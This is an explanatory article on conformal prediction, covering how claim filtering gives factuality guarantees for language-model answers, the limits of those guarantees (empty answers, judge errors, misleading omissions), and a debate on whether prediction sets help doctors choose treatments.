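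1. Split each answer into separate claims.
2. Give each claim a confidence value.
3. For each of n calibration answers, whose claims someone has labelled as true or false, find the lowest threshold above which every remaining claim is true.
4. Take the k-th smallest of these thresholds, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉.
5. From a new answer, keep only the claims whose confidence is above this value, and join them into a text.

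GPT-4 wrote the answers, split them into claims and joined the claims left after filtering. Each claim's confidence value came from either asking GPT-4 for a number between 0 and 1 or generating five more answers to the same prompt and counting how many supported the claim.

The threshold in step 3 is the highest confidence of any false claim in the answer, or 0 if the answer has no false claims. Suppose there are four calibration answers with these confidence values:

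| Calibration answer | True claims | False claims | Lowest safe threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.98, 0.85, 0.80, 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.92, 0.75 | 0.88, 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.65, 0.50 | None | 0 |

With α = 0.4, k is 0.6 × 5 = 3, and the third smallest threshold is 0.70. If a new answer has five claims with confidence values of 0.96, 0.82, 0.74, 0.66 and 0.35, the filter keeps the first three. The same threshold would leave a false claim in answer 3 and remove two true claims from answer 4, which had no errors.

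### The guarantee and the empty answer

The new answer also has a lowest safe threshold, which nobody knows yet. If its prompt is exchangeable with the calibration prompts, the rank argument for split conformal prediction applies to these thresholds, so

P(every claim kept from the new answer is true) ≥ 1 − α.

The probability applies to whole answers and is averaged over prompts and calibration sets. With a 90% target, one filtered answer in ten may still contain one or more false claims.

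Mohri and Hashimoto connect this to prediction sets through entailment. One statement entails another if the second follows from the first, and an answer's prediction set consists of all statements that entail it. The full truth, that Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky, entails the answer "Lincoln was born in Kentucky", so that answer's prediction set contains the truth. Removing claims makes an answer less specific and its prediction set larger.

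If the filter removes every claim, the empty answer counts as correct because the corresponding prediction set contains every possible statement. The proof relies on this, since there might be no safe threshold without the option of an empty answer. But a system could meet a 90% target by returning nothing for nine in ten prompts, chosen at random, and an unfiltered answer for the rest. The guarantee is therefore informative only alongside a measure of how much content the filter keeps.

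### The first results

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 prompts from each of three collections. About a quarter of GPT-4's biographies contained no false claims. Filtering raised this share to about 80% and removed around half of the claims. For questions people typed into Google, about 75% of the answers were entirely correct, and removing a quarter of the claims raised this by about 15 percentage points. For mathematics problems, removing only about a tenth of the claims produced a similar gain.

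These results come from a model released in 2023 and very small samples. Mohri and Hashimoto checked the guarantee by calibrating on a random half of the 50 answers and testing on the other half. The measured share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across splits.

One mathematics problem was to evaluate i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. GPT-4 evaluated the middle term as i instead of −i and gave 3i as the result. The filter removed both errors and left i + i⁻²⁵ + i, so the user still had to evaluate the middle term. The filter removed every claim from a biography of the Colombian high jumper Luis Guillermo Rivera, and the reply contained only a suggestion to use a search engine.

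### Uneven reliability across topics

A single threshold can satisfy the guarantee on average while letting through too many false claims on some topics. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues measured this in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), using 300 answers on each of eight topics. With a target of 80%, the share of Gemma 3 12B's filtered answers with no false claims ranged from 65% for artworks to 88% for films.

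Their remedy adapts the threshold to the prompt. They give each claim an uncertainty value and train a small neural network to estimate, from a numerical representation of the prompt, how high this value can safely be. They then divide each claim's uncertainty by the estimate and calibrate a common threshold on separate data. If this threshold is 0.9 and the network's estimate is 0.5 for one prompt and 0.2 for another, the filter keeps claims with an uncertainty of up to 0.45 for the first and 0.18 for the second. The guarantee still holds only on average over prompts, so any improvement for a particular topic is an empirical result.

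In 2024, John Cherian, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès adapted the conditional method of Gibbs and colleagues to claim filtering. The adapted method gives a guarantee for each group of prompts the user specifies. They also trained the confidence values so that the filter keeps more of the true claims. Rubashevskii and colleagues compared this method with their own and with a separate threshold for each topic.

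| Topic | One threshold | Adapted to the prompt | One threshold per topic | Group guarantees and trained confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 65.1% | 81.2% | 80.0% | 81.8% |
| Events | 74.0% | 77.7% | 79.4% | 82.8% |
| Landmarks | 79.8% | 79.3% | 80.5% | 82.2% |
| Films | 87.7% | 80.0% | 80.2% | 81.2% |
| Claims removed, average over all eight topics | 83% | 82% | 82% | 89% |

*The first four rows give the share of answers from Gemma 3 12B with no false claim after filtering. The target is 80%.*

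Separate thresholds work best if the user knows the topic of each prompt. The adaptive method works nearly as well without that information, but its results varied more between random splits than those from a single threshold did.

None of this solves the loss of content. Both the single threshold and the adaptive one removed about 81% of the true claims and left fewer than five claims per answer on average. The likely cause is that the confidence values barely separate false claims from true ones, so the filter has to remove most of both. On a measure of how well a score ranks false claims ahead of true ones, where 1 is perfect, the best score tested reached 0.24 for Gemma, compared with 0.14 for random numbers.

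### Claims that depend on one another

GPT-4's biography of the Indian high jumper Sharad Kumar stated that he had polio as a child and took up sport despite this. Mohri and Hashimoto's filtered version omitted the claim about polio but still included the statement that he pursued his passion "despite his condition". Such a gap is more serious in a mathematical proof. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) gives the example of the proof that √2 is irrational, where "p² is even" is justified only if the earlier step "p² = 2q²" remains.

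Rubin-Toles and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with a method called coherent factuality. It draws a graph of which claims depend on which, and when it removes a claim, it also removes every claim that depends on it. Suppose a proof has four steps, each of which depends on the one before, and only the second has low confidence. Ordinary filtering keeps the first, third and fourth steps, while coherent factuality keeps only the first. The guarantee is stronger, because all the remaining steps must be correct and supported, but the method removes more content. Hittesdorf and colleagues found that it removed up to 60% of the true claims at error rates below 10%.

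They blame this partly on the confidence values, which count how often a claim recurs in other answers, and they train a model to produce better ones. Such training needs to know how a small change in the values affects the number of true claims kept, but a claim is either kept or removed, so a small change usually has no effect. During training they therefore replace this decision with a number between 0 and 1,

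1/(1 + e^(−(τ − r)/T)),

where r is the claim's estimated risk of being false, τ is the threshold and T controls how gradual the transition is. With τ = 0.5 and r = 0.4, the number is 0.73 for T = 0.1 and almost 1 for T = 0.01. They treat the dependencies between claims and the calibration in a similar way. In use, they return to the original method with the trained confidence values, so the guarantee is unaffected.

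They tested this on 202 mathematics problems, with solutions by GPT-5 mini, and on FELM, a collection of 710 problems in reasoning, mathematics, science and general knowledge. In the best cases, the trained values kept more true claims than the values based on recurrence, by 141% on the mathematics problems and 61% on FELM.

### Certified beginnings of a chain of reasoning

A language model's reasoning often contains several correct steps before the first error. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps the steps before the first one whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold, and passes the rest on for review or repair. The method does not need a graph, because all the steps before a kept step are also kept.

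The method chooses the threshold by conformal risk control, with a loss of 1 if the kept steps contain an error and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold never shortens the kept part, so it never lowers the loss. The method takes the highest threshold that meets the limit. With α = 0.05 and 99 calibration examples, the kept part may contain an error in at most four examples. If no threshold qualifies, the method keeps nothing.

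In one example, a boy has 30 fire, 20 grass and 40 water cards, loses 8 water cards and buys 14 grass cards. The question is what percentage of his cards are now water cards. The model correctly found that he started with 90 cards and had 32 water cards left, but then gave the new total as 104 instead of 96. This step had an estimated risk of 0.473, above the threshold of 0.156, so the method kept only the two steps before it. Starting from those two steps, the repair produced the correct answer, 33%. The last four steps of the original solution, which calculated 32/104 and gave an answer of 31%, each had a risk below 0.05, so a filter that judged each step separately would have kept them.

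With α = 0.05, the method kept 97.2% of the steps in a collection of arithmetic problems, while accepting or rejecting each solution as a whole kept 95.8%. On school mathematics problems the figures were 81.6% and 77.9%, but their confidence intervals overlapped. The guarantee holds on average over problems and covers only the kept steps, so the repaired ending can still be wrong.

### Filtering answers based on a reference text

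In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up documents and gives them to the language model with the question. Chen, Chen and colleagues studied how well claim filtering works in such systems in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (2026). To separate the effect of filtering from that of a bad search, they gave the model a reference text they assumed was sufficient to answer the question.

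The tests used biographies of 601 people paired with their Wikipedia pages, about 1,000 questions from Google users paired with a passage containing the answer, and about 1,000 mathematics problems paired with background material written by GPT-5 nano. GPT-5 nano also split the answers into claims, labelled the claims as true or false, and joined the claims left after filtering. In many of the tests, it wrote the answers too. The confidence values came from 13 open language models in four families (Qwen3, Llama 3, SmolLM2 and gpt-oss), with 135 million to 117 billion parameters, or from much smaller entailment models, which estimate whether a claim follows from the reference text.

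The usual measure, empirical factuality, is the share of filtered answers in which every remaining claim is true, and it counts empty answers as true. Chen and colleagues therefore add measures of what the user receives. If filtering 100 answers leaves 60 empty, and 10 of the other 40 still contain a false claim, empirical factuality is 90%, but only 75% of the non-empty answers are free of false claims.

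| Measure | What it counts | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical factuality | Answers with no false claim, including empty ones | 90% |
| Non-empty rate | Answers with at least one claim left | 40% |
| Non-vacuous factuality | Non-empty answers with no false claim | 75% |

They also use "power", the share of true claims that survive filtering, and "sufficient correctness", the share of answers that still contain enough correct information to answer the question. If 80 of the 100 answers were sufficient before filtering and 30 are afterwards, sufficient correctness is 30%. The conditional version counts only the 80 answers that were sufficient before filtering, so it is 30/80, or 37.5%. Chen and colleagues report that the conditional figure was consistently at least as high as the unconditional one, but their formula guarantees this.

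At strict targets, the filter kept few true claims and left many answers empty, whatever the source of the confidence values. Larger models did not reliably give better confidence values, and in the Qwen3 family the model with 0.6 billion parameters sometimes did better than much larger ones. Asking a model for a number worked better than asking for a yes or no, and averaging several responses also helped. On the biographies, a small entailment model that compared each claim with the whole reference text matched or outperformed the language models, but on the mathematics problems the language models kept more true claims. Chen and colleagues estimate that the entailment model needs less than a hundredth of the computation of gpt-oss-20b, although their estimates for processing the same amount of text once imply a factor of about 30.

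### When plausible false claims are added

Chen and colleagues tested how far the guarantee depends on exchangeability by setting the threshold with Mohri and Hashimoto's 50 labelled GPT-4 answers and then filtering answers by small open models. Factuality often fell below the target, especially on mathematics problems. Some entailment models still met the target for answers by Qwen3 4B, but only by removing far more true claims. They were less reliable for answers by other models. Part of the shortfall may be due to a change of judge, since people had labelled the GPT-4 answers and GPT-5 nano labelled the new ones.

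In a harsher test, 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers were replaced with plausible false ones. GPT-5 nano wrote each false claim from the question and the reference text, then judged whether it might have made the same error. If not, it wrote another. With the old threshold, factuality dropped sharply as the share of false replacements rose. On the mathematics problems, where a small change to a number is enough to make a claim false, it fell sharply even when only 10% of the true claims were replaced.

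A few added claims can lower factuality this much because a single false claim makes the whole answer count as wrong. Suppose two of an answer's eight claims are replaced with false ones, and the filter has a 20% chance of missing each. If these events are independent, the filter catches both only 64% of the time, so factuality falls from 90% to about 58%.

Adding false claims to the calibration answers too restored factuality when these claims made up at least as large a share there as in the test answers. When they made up 10% of the calibration claims but 25% of the test claims, factuality stayed far below the target. Even with matching shares, the higher threshold left many more answers empty because the confidence values did not separate the added claims from true ones.

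The guarantee only covers answers similar to the calibration answers, so these tests don't contradict it. The added claims were also unusually hard to detect, and nobody knows how common such claims are in practice. But a user who changes the language model or the source of the confidence values should calibrate again.

### What counts as true

The labels on the calibration answers determine what "true" means in the guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels, so they labelled claims themselves using Google searches. They counted subjective claims as true and unverifiable ones as false.

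Chen and colleagues count a biographical claim as true if the reference text supports it. If a Wikipedia page gives the wrong year of birth, the wrong year counts as true and the right year as false. A true claim that the page doesn't mention also counts as false. The guarantee is therefore about agreement with the reference text rather than truth, though agreement may be all that the user of a retrieval system wants.

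Using a model as the judge adds another source of error. In the example with four calibration answers, the correct threshold was 0.70. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts the false claim in answer 3, which has a confidence of 0.88. That answer's lowest safe threshold falls to 0.55, and so does the common threshold. The filter then keeps the new answer's claim with a confidence of 0.66, which it would have removed at 0.70. If the judge instead wrongly rejects the true claim in answer 4 that has a confidence of 0.90, the common threshold rises to 0.88, and only one of the new answer's five claims remains.

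Wrongly rejecting true claims therefore costs content but doesn't weaken the guarantee, whereas wrongly accepting false ones does. As with sets of whole answers, the guarantee applies to the judge's verdicts:

P(the judge would accept every claim kept) ≥ 1 − α.

Suppose the filter keeps four claims per answer, the judge accepts all four in 90% of answers, and 3% of the claims in those answers are false. If the errors are independent, about 11% of the accepted answers contain at least one false claim (1 − 0.97⁴), so only about 80% of all filtered answers are free of false claims. Testing on more answers with the same judge would not reveal these errors. The problem is worse if the judge and the model that supplies the confidence values make the same mistake, because the false claim then gets a high confidence and a label of "true".

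Chen and colleagues checked GPT-5 nano against two students on 200 biographical claims. It agreed with one student on 76.5% of the claims and with the other on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on only 73.0%. They conclude that it performs about as well as a human annotator, but the students' disagreement suggests that human labels aren't a reliable standard here either. If two judges agree on each claim 77% of the time, independently across claims, they agree on every claim in a four-claim answer only about 35% of the time. Agreement may be higher for the claims that survive filtering, since these are probably clearer.

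Rubashevskii and colleagues had GPT-4o label their claims and compared its labels with human judgements on 40 claims. GPT-4o scored 0.898 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, and most of its errors were rejections of true claims. Rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one, but 40 claims are too few to show that GPT-4o rarely accepts false claims. More human labels would help, though labelling 1,000 calibration answers with 20 claims each would take 20,000 judgements.

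### True claims that mislead

Even with a perfect judge, removing claims can make an answer misleading. Suppose a model tells a patient that a drug lowers blood pressure, that most people tolerate it well and that it is dangerous during pregnancy. If the third claim has the lowest confidence, the filter may remove only that one. The other two are true, so the answer counts as correct, but a pregnant patient may conclude that the drug is safe for her.

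In a similar example from Mohri and Hashimoto, GPT-4 was asked about John Estes. It listed four people of that name, with a warning that it couldn't determine which one the user meant. Filtering removed the warning and everyone except the blues musician Sleepy John Estes. A user who wanted to know about the American football player of the same name would have received a correct biography of the musician instead.

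The guarantee cannot rule this out, because removing a claim never makes the remaining ones false. Sufficient correctness penalises some omissions, but only if the missing information is necessary to answer the question. If the patient had asked only whether the drug lowers blood pressure, the answer without the warning would count as sufficient. A system could keep each warning with the claim it qualifies, as coherent factuality keeps a step with its premises. But it would first have to identify which claims a reader needs to see together.

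## What prediction sets do for decisions

A doctor who has a valid list of diagnoses still has to choose a treatment. In 2024 Ben Recht, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned in a series of blog posts whether conformal prediction helps with such choices. Cherian wrote his introduction to the method in response. In *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?*, Jessica Hullman, who studies how people make decisions with data and models, accepted most of Recht's criticisms but not his conclusion.

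### Recht's criticisms and the replies

Recht argues that a doctor wants to know how likely the list of diagnoses for a particular patient is to contain the right one, which marginal coverage doesn't measure. He thinks such guarantees are misleading because they conflate the probability that the algorithm is correct with the probability that a particular prediction is correct.

Cherian's reply concerns the average over calibration sets. With 100 calibration examples and a target miss rate of 10%, using n + 1 instead of n in the formula for the threshold raises average coverage from 89.1% to 90.1%. This increase is small compared with the variation between calibration sets that worries Recht, which has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Cherian concludes that the exact guarantee matters most when the calibration set is small and the target miss rate is very low. Otherwise,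 he thinks the method's real contribution is the score and the use of separate calibration data. More calibration data would reduce the variation between calibration sets, but the guarantee would still be an average over patients.

Hullman agrees that doctors would prefer coverage for each patient. She thinks Recht overlooks the methods that guarantee coverage for each class or come closer to conditional coverage. Recht's complaint reminds her of the usual one about confidence intervals, but she suspects that conformal sets may mislead some people more, because each set is for one patient even if the guarantee isn't specific to that patient.

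Some medical writers misinterpret conformal prediction. Hullman's *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* cites a commentary in *Nature Medicine* that recommends conformal prediction as a source of "personalized measures of uncertainty". Other papers describe the nonconformity score as a measure of how unusual a patient is. A doctor who believed this might take a small prediction set as a sign that the patient resembles earlier ones, but the set can also be small because the classifier is confident about a patient unlike any in its training data.

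An average over cases suits an organisation that bears the total cost of many similar decisions. A reader of Hullman's post who predicts individual health insurance claims reported very good coverage over long periods, although he had expected the COVID-19 pandemic to ruin it. He also saw why an individual patient might not care about the average. A biopsy rule that finds most cases of a disease in the population may still be a poor reason for one person to have an invasive test.

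Recht also objects that acting on a prediction often changes the data, which breaks exchangeability. Hullman grants this but replies that at any given moment the doctor has a model and a decision to make. The open question for her is whether a prediction set with a slightly wrong guarantee is still better than the model's top answer alone.

Recht's other argument is about recourse, the chance to correct a mistake. He writes that if a doctor can revise the treatment later, "it almost doesn't matter if your prediction bands were correct". Single predictions and later corrections would then be enough for nearly optimal decisions. One example is model predictive control, which engineers use for tasks such as heating and cooling buildings. The controller plans from one forecast, carries out the first step, and then forecasts and plans again. It can work well without explicitly accounting for uncertainty.

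In a comment on Hullman's post, the statistician Andrew Gelman accepts this for a long sequence of small decisions but not for one large decision with little room to adapt. His example is a forecast that a candidate will get 49% of the vote, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Someone who keeps only the 49% will conclude that the candidate will lose, but if there are two candidates and the errors are normal, the chance of winning is about 37%. Another commenter points out that after a wrong diagnosis, the remaining treatment options are usually worse than the original ones.

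Hullman adds that a list may remind a hurried doctor of a condition they would have overlooked, though it may also distract them with irrelevant ones. A list could help in this way even if its coverage guarantee were wrong.

Finally, Recht complains that researchers care about guarantees whether or not the resulting sets are useful. Two calibration examples are enough for a valid 95% prediction set, but by the usual convention that set contains every possible answer. Hullman's general reply is that nobody can judge a prediction set without knowing the decision it informs, how the set was made, and what the decision-maker would have used instead.

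### Acting on a single answer

The 90% coverage need not hold among patients whose list has only one diagnosis, but users can easily assume that it does. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients get a list with one diagnosis, which is right for 400 of them, and the other 500 get longer lists that always contain the right diagnosis. Coverage is 900 out of 1,000, the promised 90%. But a doctor who treats patients for the only diagnosis listed, without further tests, is wrong for one in five of them.

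The length of the list can still be informative. If the most likely diagnosis is right for only 60% of the patients with longer lists, the doctor has good reason to worry more about them. But the 90% figure does not apply to the single diagnoses, which are right 80% of the time.

One commenter on Hullman's post thinks this misreading is a reason not to show users such sets directly. Hullman suggests that a system could instead withhold single answers and very small sets. A hospital could also measure the error rate of single diagnoses in patients whose true diagnosis it knows. With 500 such patients, the measured rate would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

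### Choosing a treatment from a set

In decision theory, the value of a prediction depends on the choices it leads to. Calculating that value requires utilities, which are numbers that measure how good each outcome is. For example, if a patient has either pneumonia or a pulmonary embolism, and the doctor can prescribe antibiotics, a blood thinner or both, each combination of illness and treatment needs a utility.

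| Treatment | Utility if it is pneumonia | Utility if it is an embolism |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | 90 | 10 |
| Blood thinner | 10 | 90 |
| Both | 80 | 80 |

These invented numbers are meant to include everything the doctor cares about, such as side effects, and a loss of ten points is meant to be equally bad anywhere on the scale.

A cautious doctor can find the worst utility of each treatment among the listed diagnoses, and choose the treatment for which this is highest. This is the max–min rule. If the list contains only pneumonia, the doctor prescribes antibiotics, with a utility of at least 90. If it contains both diagnoses, the doctor prescribes both treatments, with a utility of 80. Whenever the list contains the right diagnosis, the patient's utility is at least this floor, so

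P(utility ≥ floor) ≥ 1 − α.

Shayan Kiyani and colleagues proved in 2025 that well-chosen prediction sets are optimal for a doctor who wants the highest possible floor, averaged over patients, and accepts that a share α of patients will fall below theirs. Suppose a rule gives each patient a treatment and a floor, and the floor holds for at least a share 1 − α of patients. Each patient's prediction set can then be defined as all the diagnoses under which the chosen treatment would reach the floor. This set contains the right diagnosis exactly when the patient's utility reaches the floor, so the sets have coverage of at least 1 − α. Applying the max–min rule to them gives floors at least as high as the original ones.

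The best prediction set for a decision is not necessarily the smallest. If two diagnoses call for the same treatment and lead to the same utility, listing both does not make the decision worse.

However, this goal ignores how bad the outcomes are for patients below the floor. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 patients have a 5% probability of an embolism and the other 100 have a 40% probability. Suppose also that the classifier's probabilities are exactly right, the score is one minus the probability, and the calibration set is large.

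| Target coverage | List for the 900 low-risk patients | List for the 100 high-risk patients | Embolisms treated with antibiotics alone | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | 85 | 83.2 |
| 95% | Pneumonia | Both diagnoses | 45 | 85.4 |
| 99% | Both diagnoses | Both diagnoses | 0 | 80.0 |

With a 90% target, embolism never appears in a prediction set, because only 8.5% of patients have one. Every patient gets antibiotics and a stated minimum utility of 90, which holds for 91.5% of them. No treatment can give a utility above 90, so by this standard the result is perfect. The result would be the same if an untreated embolism had a utility of −1,000 instead of 10.

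### When a probability serves better

A classifier's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients it gives a 40% probability of embolism have one. If p is a patient's calibrated probability of embolism, antibiotics alone have an average utility of 90 − 80p and both treatments together have 80, so antibiotics alone are better when p is below 12.5%. The low-risk patients should get antibiotics alone and the high-risk ones both treatments, which gives an average utility of 85.4.

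The 95% sets led to the same choices, but only because 95% happened to be a suitable target. With a calibrated probability, the doctor doesn't have to choose an error rate, because the break-even point follows from the utilities. If an untreated embolism had a utility of −1,000, the break-even point would fall to about 0.9%, and everyone would get both treatments.

A doctor can work out the prediction set from the probabilities and the threshold, but can't recover the probabilities from the set. So a doctor who has calibrated probabilities for all the diagnoses, and uses them perfectly, can't make better decisions with the set alone. To make the best use of a set, the doctor would need to know how common each diagnosis is among patients with the same set, and the coverage guarantee doesn't provide this.

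One reason for hospitals to keep doctors involved is that they often know something the model does not. Suppose a low-risk patient has a test result that is four times as likely with an embolism as with pneumonia, and that the result adds information beyond the record. The probability of an embolism rises from 5% to about 17%, so the doctor should now prescribe both treatments. A doctor who had only a list with pneumonia on it could not make this update, because the list gives no probabilities.

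Ranking cases also requires probabilities. A reader of another post by Hullman compares two people on probation. The first has a 10% risk of a violent offence and an 80% risk of a non-violent one, and the second has risks of 20% and 5%. The first person's expected harm is higher if a violent offence is five times as bad as a non-violent one (1.3 compared with 1.05), but the second person's is higher if it is ten times as bad (2.05 compared with 1.8). A list of the offences each person might commit isn't enough to decide whom to supervise more closely.

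Prediction sets do better when the probabilities are wrong but still rank the patients correctly. Suppose the classifier gives the low-risk patients a 2% probability of embolism and the high-risk patients 10%. Because 10% is below the break-even point, a doctor who trusts these figures prescribes antibiotics to everyone, and average utility falls to 83.2. The 95% prediction sets are the same as before, because calibration corrects the threshold.

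But the hospital could use the same calibration patients to correct the probabilities, since it would find that 40% of those given a 10% probability of an embolism had one. This is easy for one diagnosis and much harder for all eight together. Even if the classifier rounded its probabilities to the nearest tenth, there would be 19,448 possible combinations, and few would have enough patients. A doctor who only has to decide about a blood thinner may need only the probability of an embolism.

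The treatment example also shows when Recht is right about recourse. Suppose the doctor can start with antibiotics, examine the patient again the next day and still treat an embolism then, and that this delayed treatment has a utility of 70. Antibiotics alone are the better start unless the probability of an embolism exceeds 50%. Every patient in the example should therefore start with antibiotics, and neither a list nor a probability changes the decision. If an embolism is likely to kill the patient before the second examination, the utility of delaying treatment is much lower and the prediction matters again.

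### Experiments with people

Real users don't use probabilities or prediction sets perfectly. Hullman describes her group's experiment, *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), in which people labelled photographs with no help, with the model's top answer and its probability, with its top ten answers and their probabilities, or with a conformal prediction set with 95% target coverage. Some images came from the same distribution as the training data, and the group altered others so that they did not.

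On the ordinary images, the prediction sets offered little advantage over the other two kinds of help, and they lowered accuracy for some types of image. On the altered images, people were slightly more accurate with the sets, which is surprising because these sets were so long. They averaged about 17 labels for easy images and 61 for hard ones, compared with about 11 and 30 for ordinary images, and some had more than 100.

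On the altered images, the sets had an advantage that does not depend on how people read them. They contained the right label for 95% of the images in the test, compared with 83% for the top ten answers and 70% for the top answer. Hullman therefore thinks the results apply mainly where a user expects conformal sets to hold up better than other displays after a shift, and she doubts that users would often know this in advance. Coverage never fell far below its target in the experiment, so the results could not show what happens when it does.

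People were generally less accurate than the model, and even with its help they did better than the model in only a few cases. Accepting the model's answers would usually have been better for this task. Hullman would have preferred to study medical decisions, but physicians are hard to recruit.

Jesse Cresswell and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable result in a preregistered randomised trial. People were more accurate with conformal prediction sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage guarantee, and the difference was statistically significant. The gain must therefore have come from giving fewer answers for easy cases and more for hard ones. The trial does not show whether calibrated probabilities would have helped as much.

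In both experiments the set was only advice. Eleni Straitouri and colleagues have studied systems that require people to choose from the set, and the harm this can cause. Suppose a doctor working alone would diagnose 700 of 1,000 patients correctly, and the sets omit the right diagnosis for 50 patients. If the doctor would have been right about 30 of those 50, the restriction causes 30 errors. If the sets also prevent 150 of the doctor's own mistakes, the total rises to 820 correct diagnoses, but those 30 patients are worse off than without the system.

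A hospital can limit this harm with conformal risk control. The loss is 1 if the doctor would have been right alone and the list omits the right diagnosis, and 0 otherwise. Longer lists never increase this loss, and the hospital can calculate it from diagnoses that doctors made without help. The loss misses some of the harm if a list that contains the right diagnosis can still mislead a doctor who would have been right alone. A limit of 1% would allow the system to overrule a correct doctor for at most ten patients in 1,000 on average, but the longer lists would probably prevent fewer than 150 mistakes.
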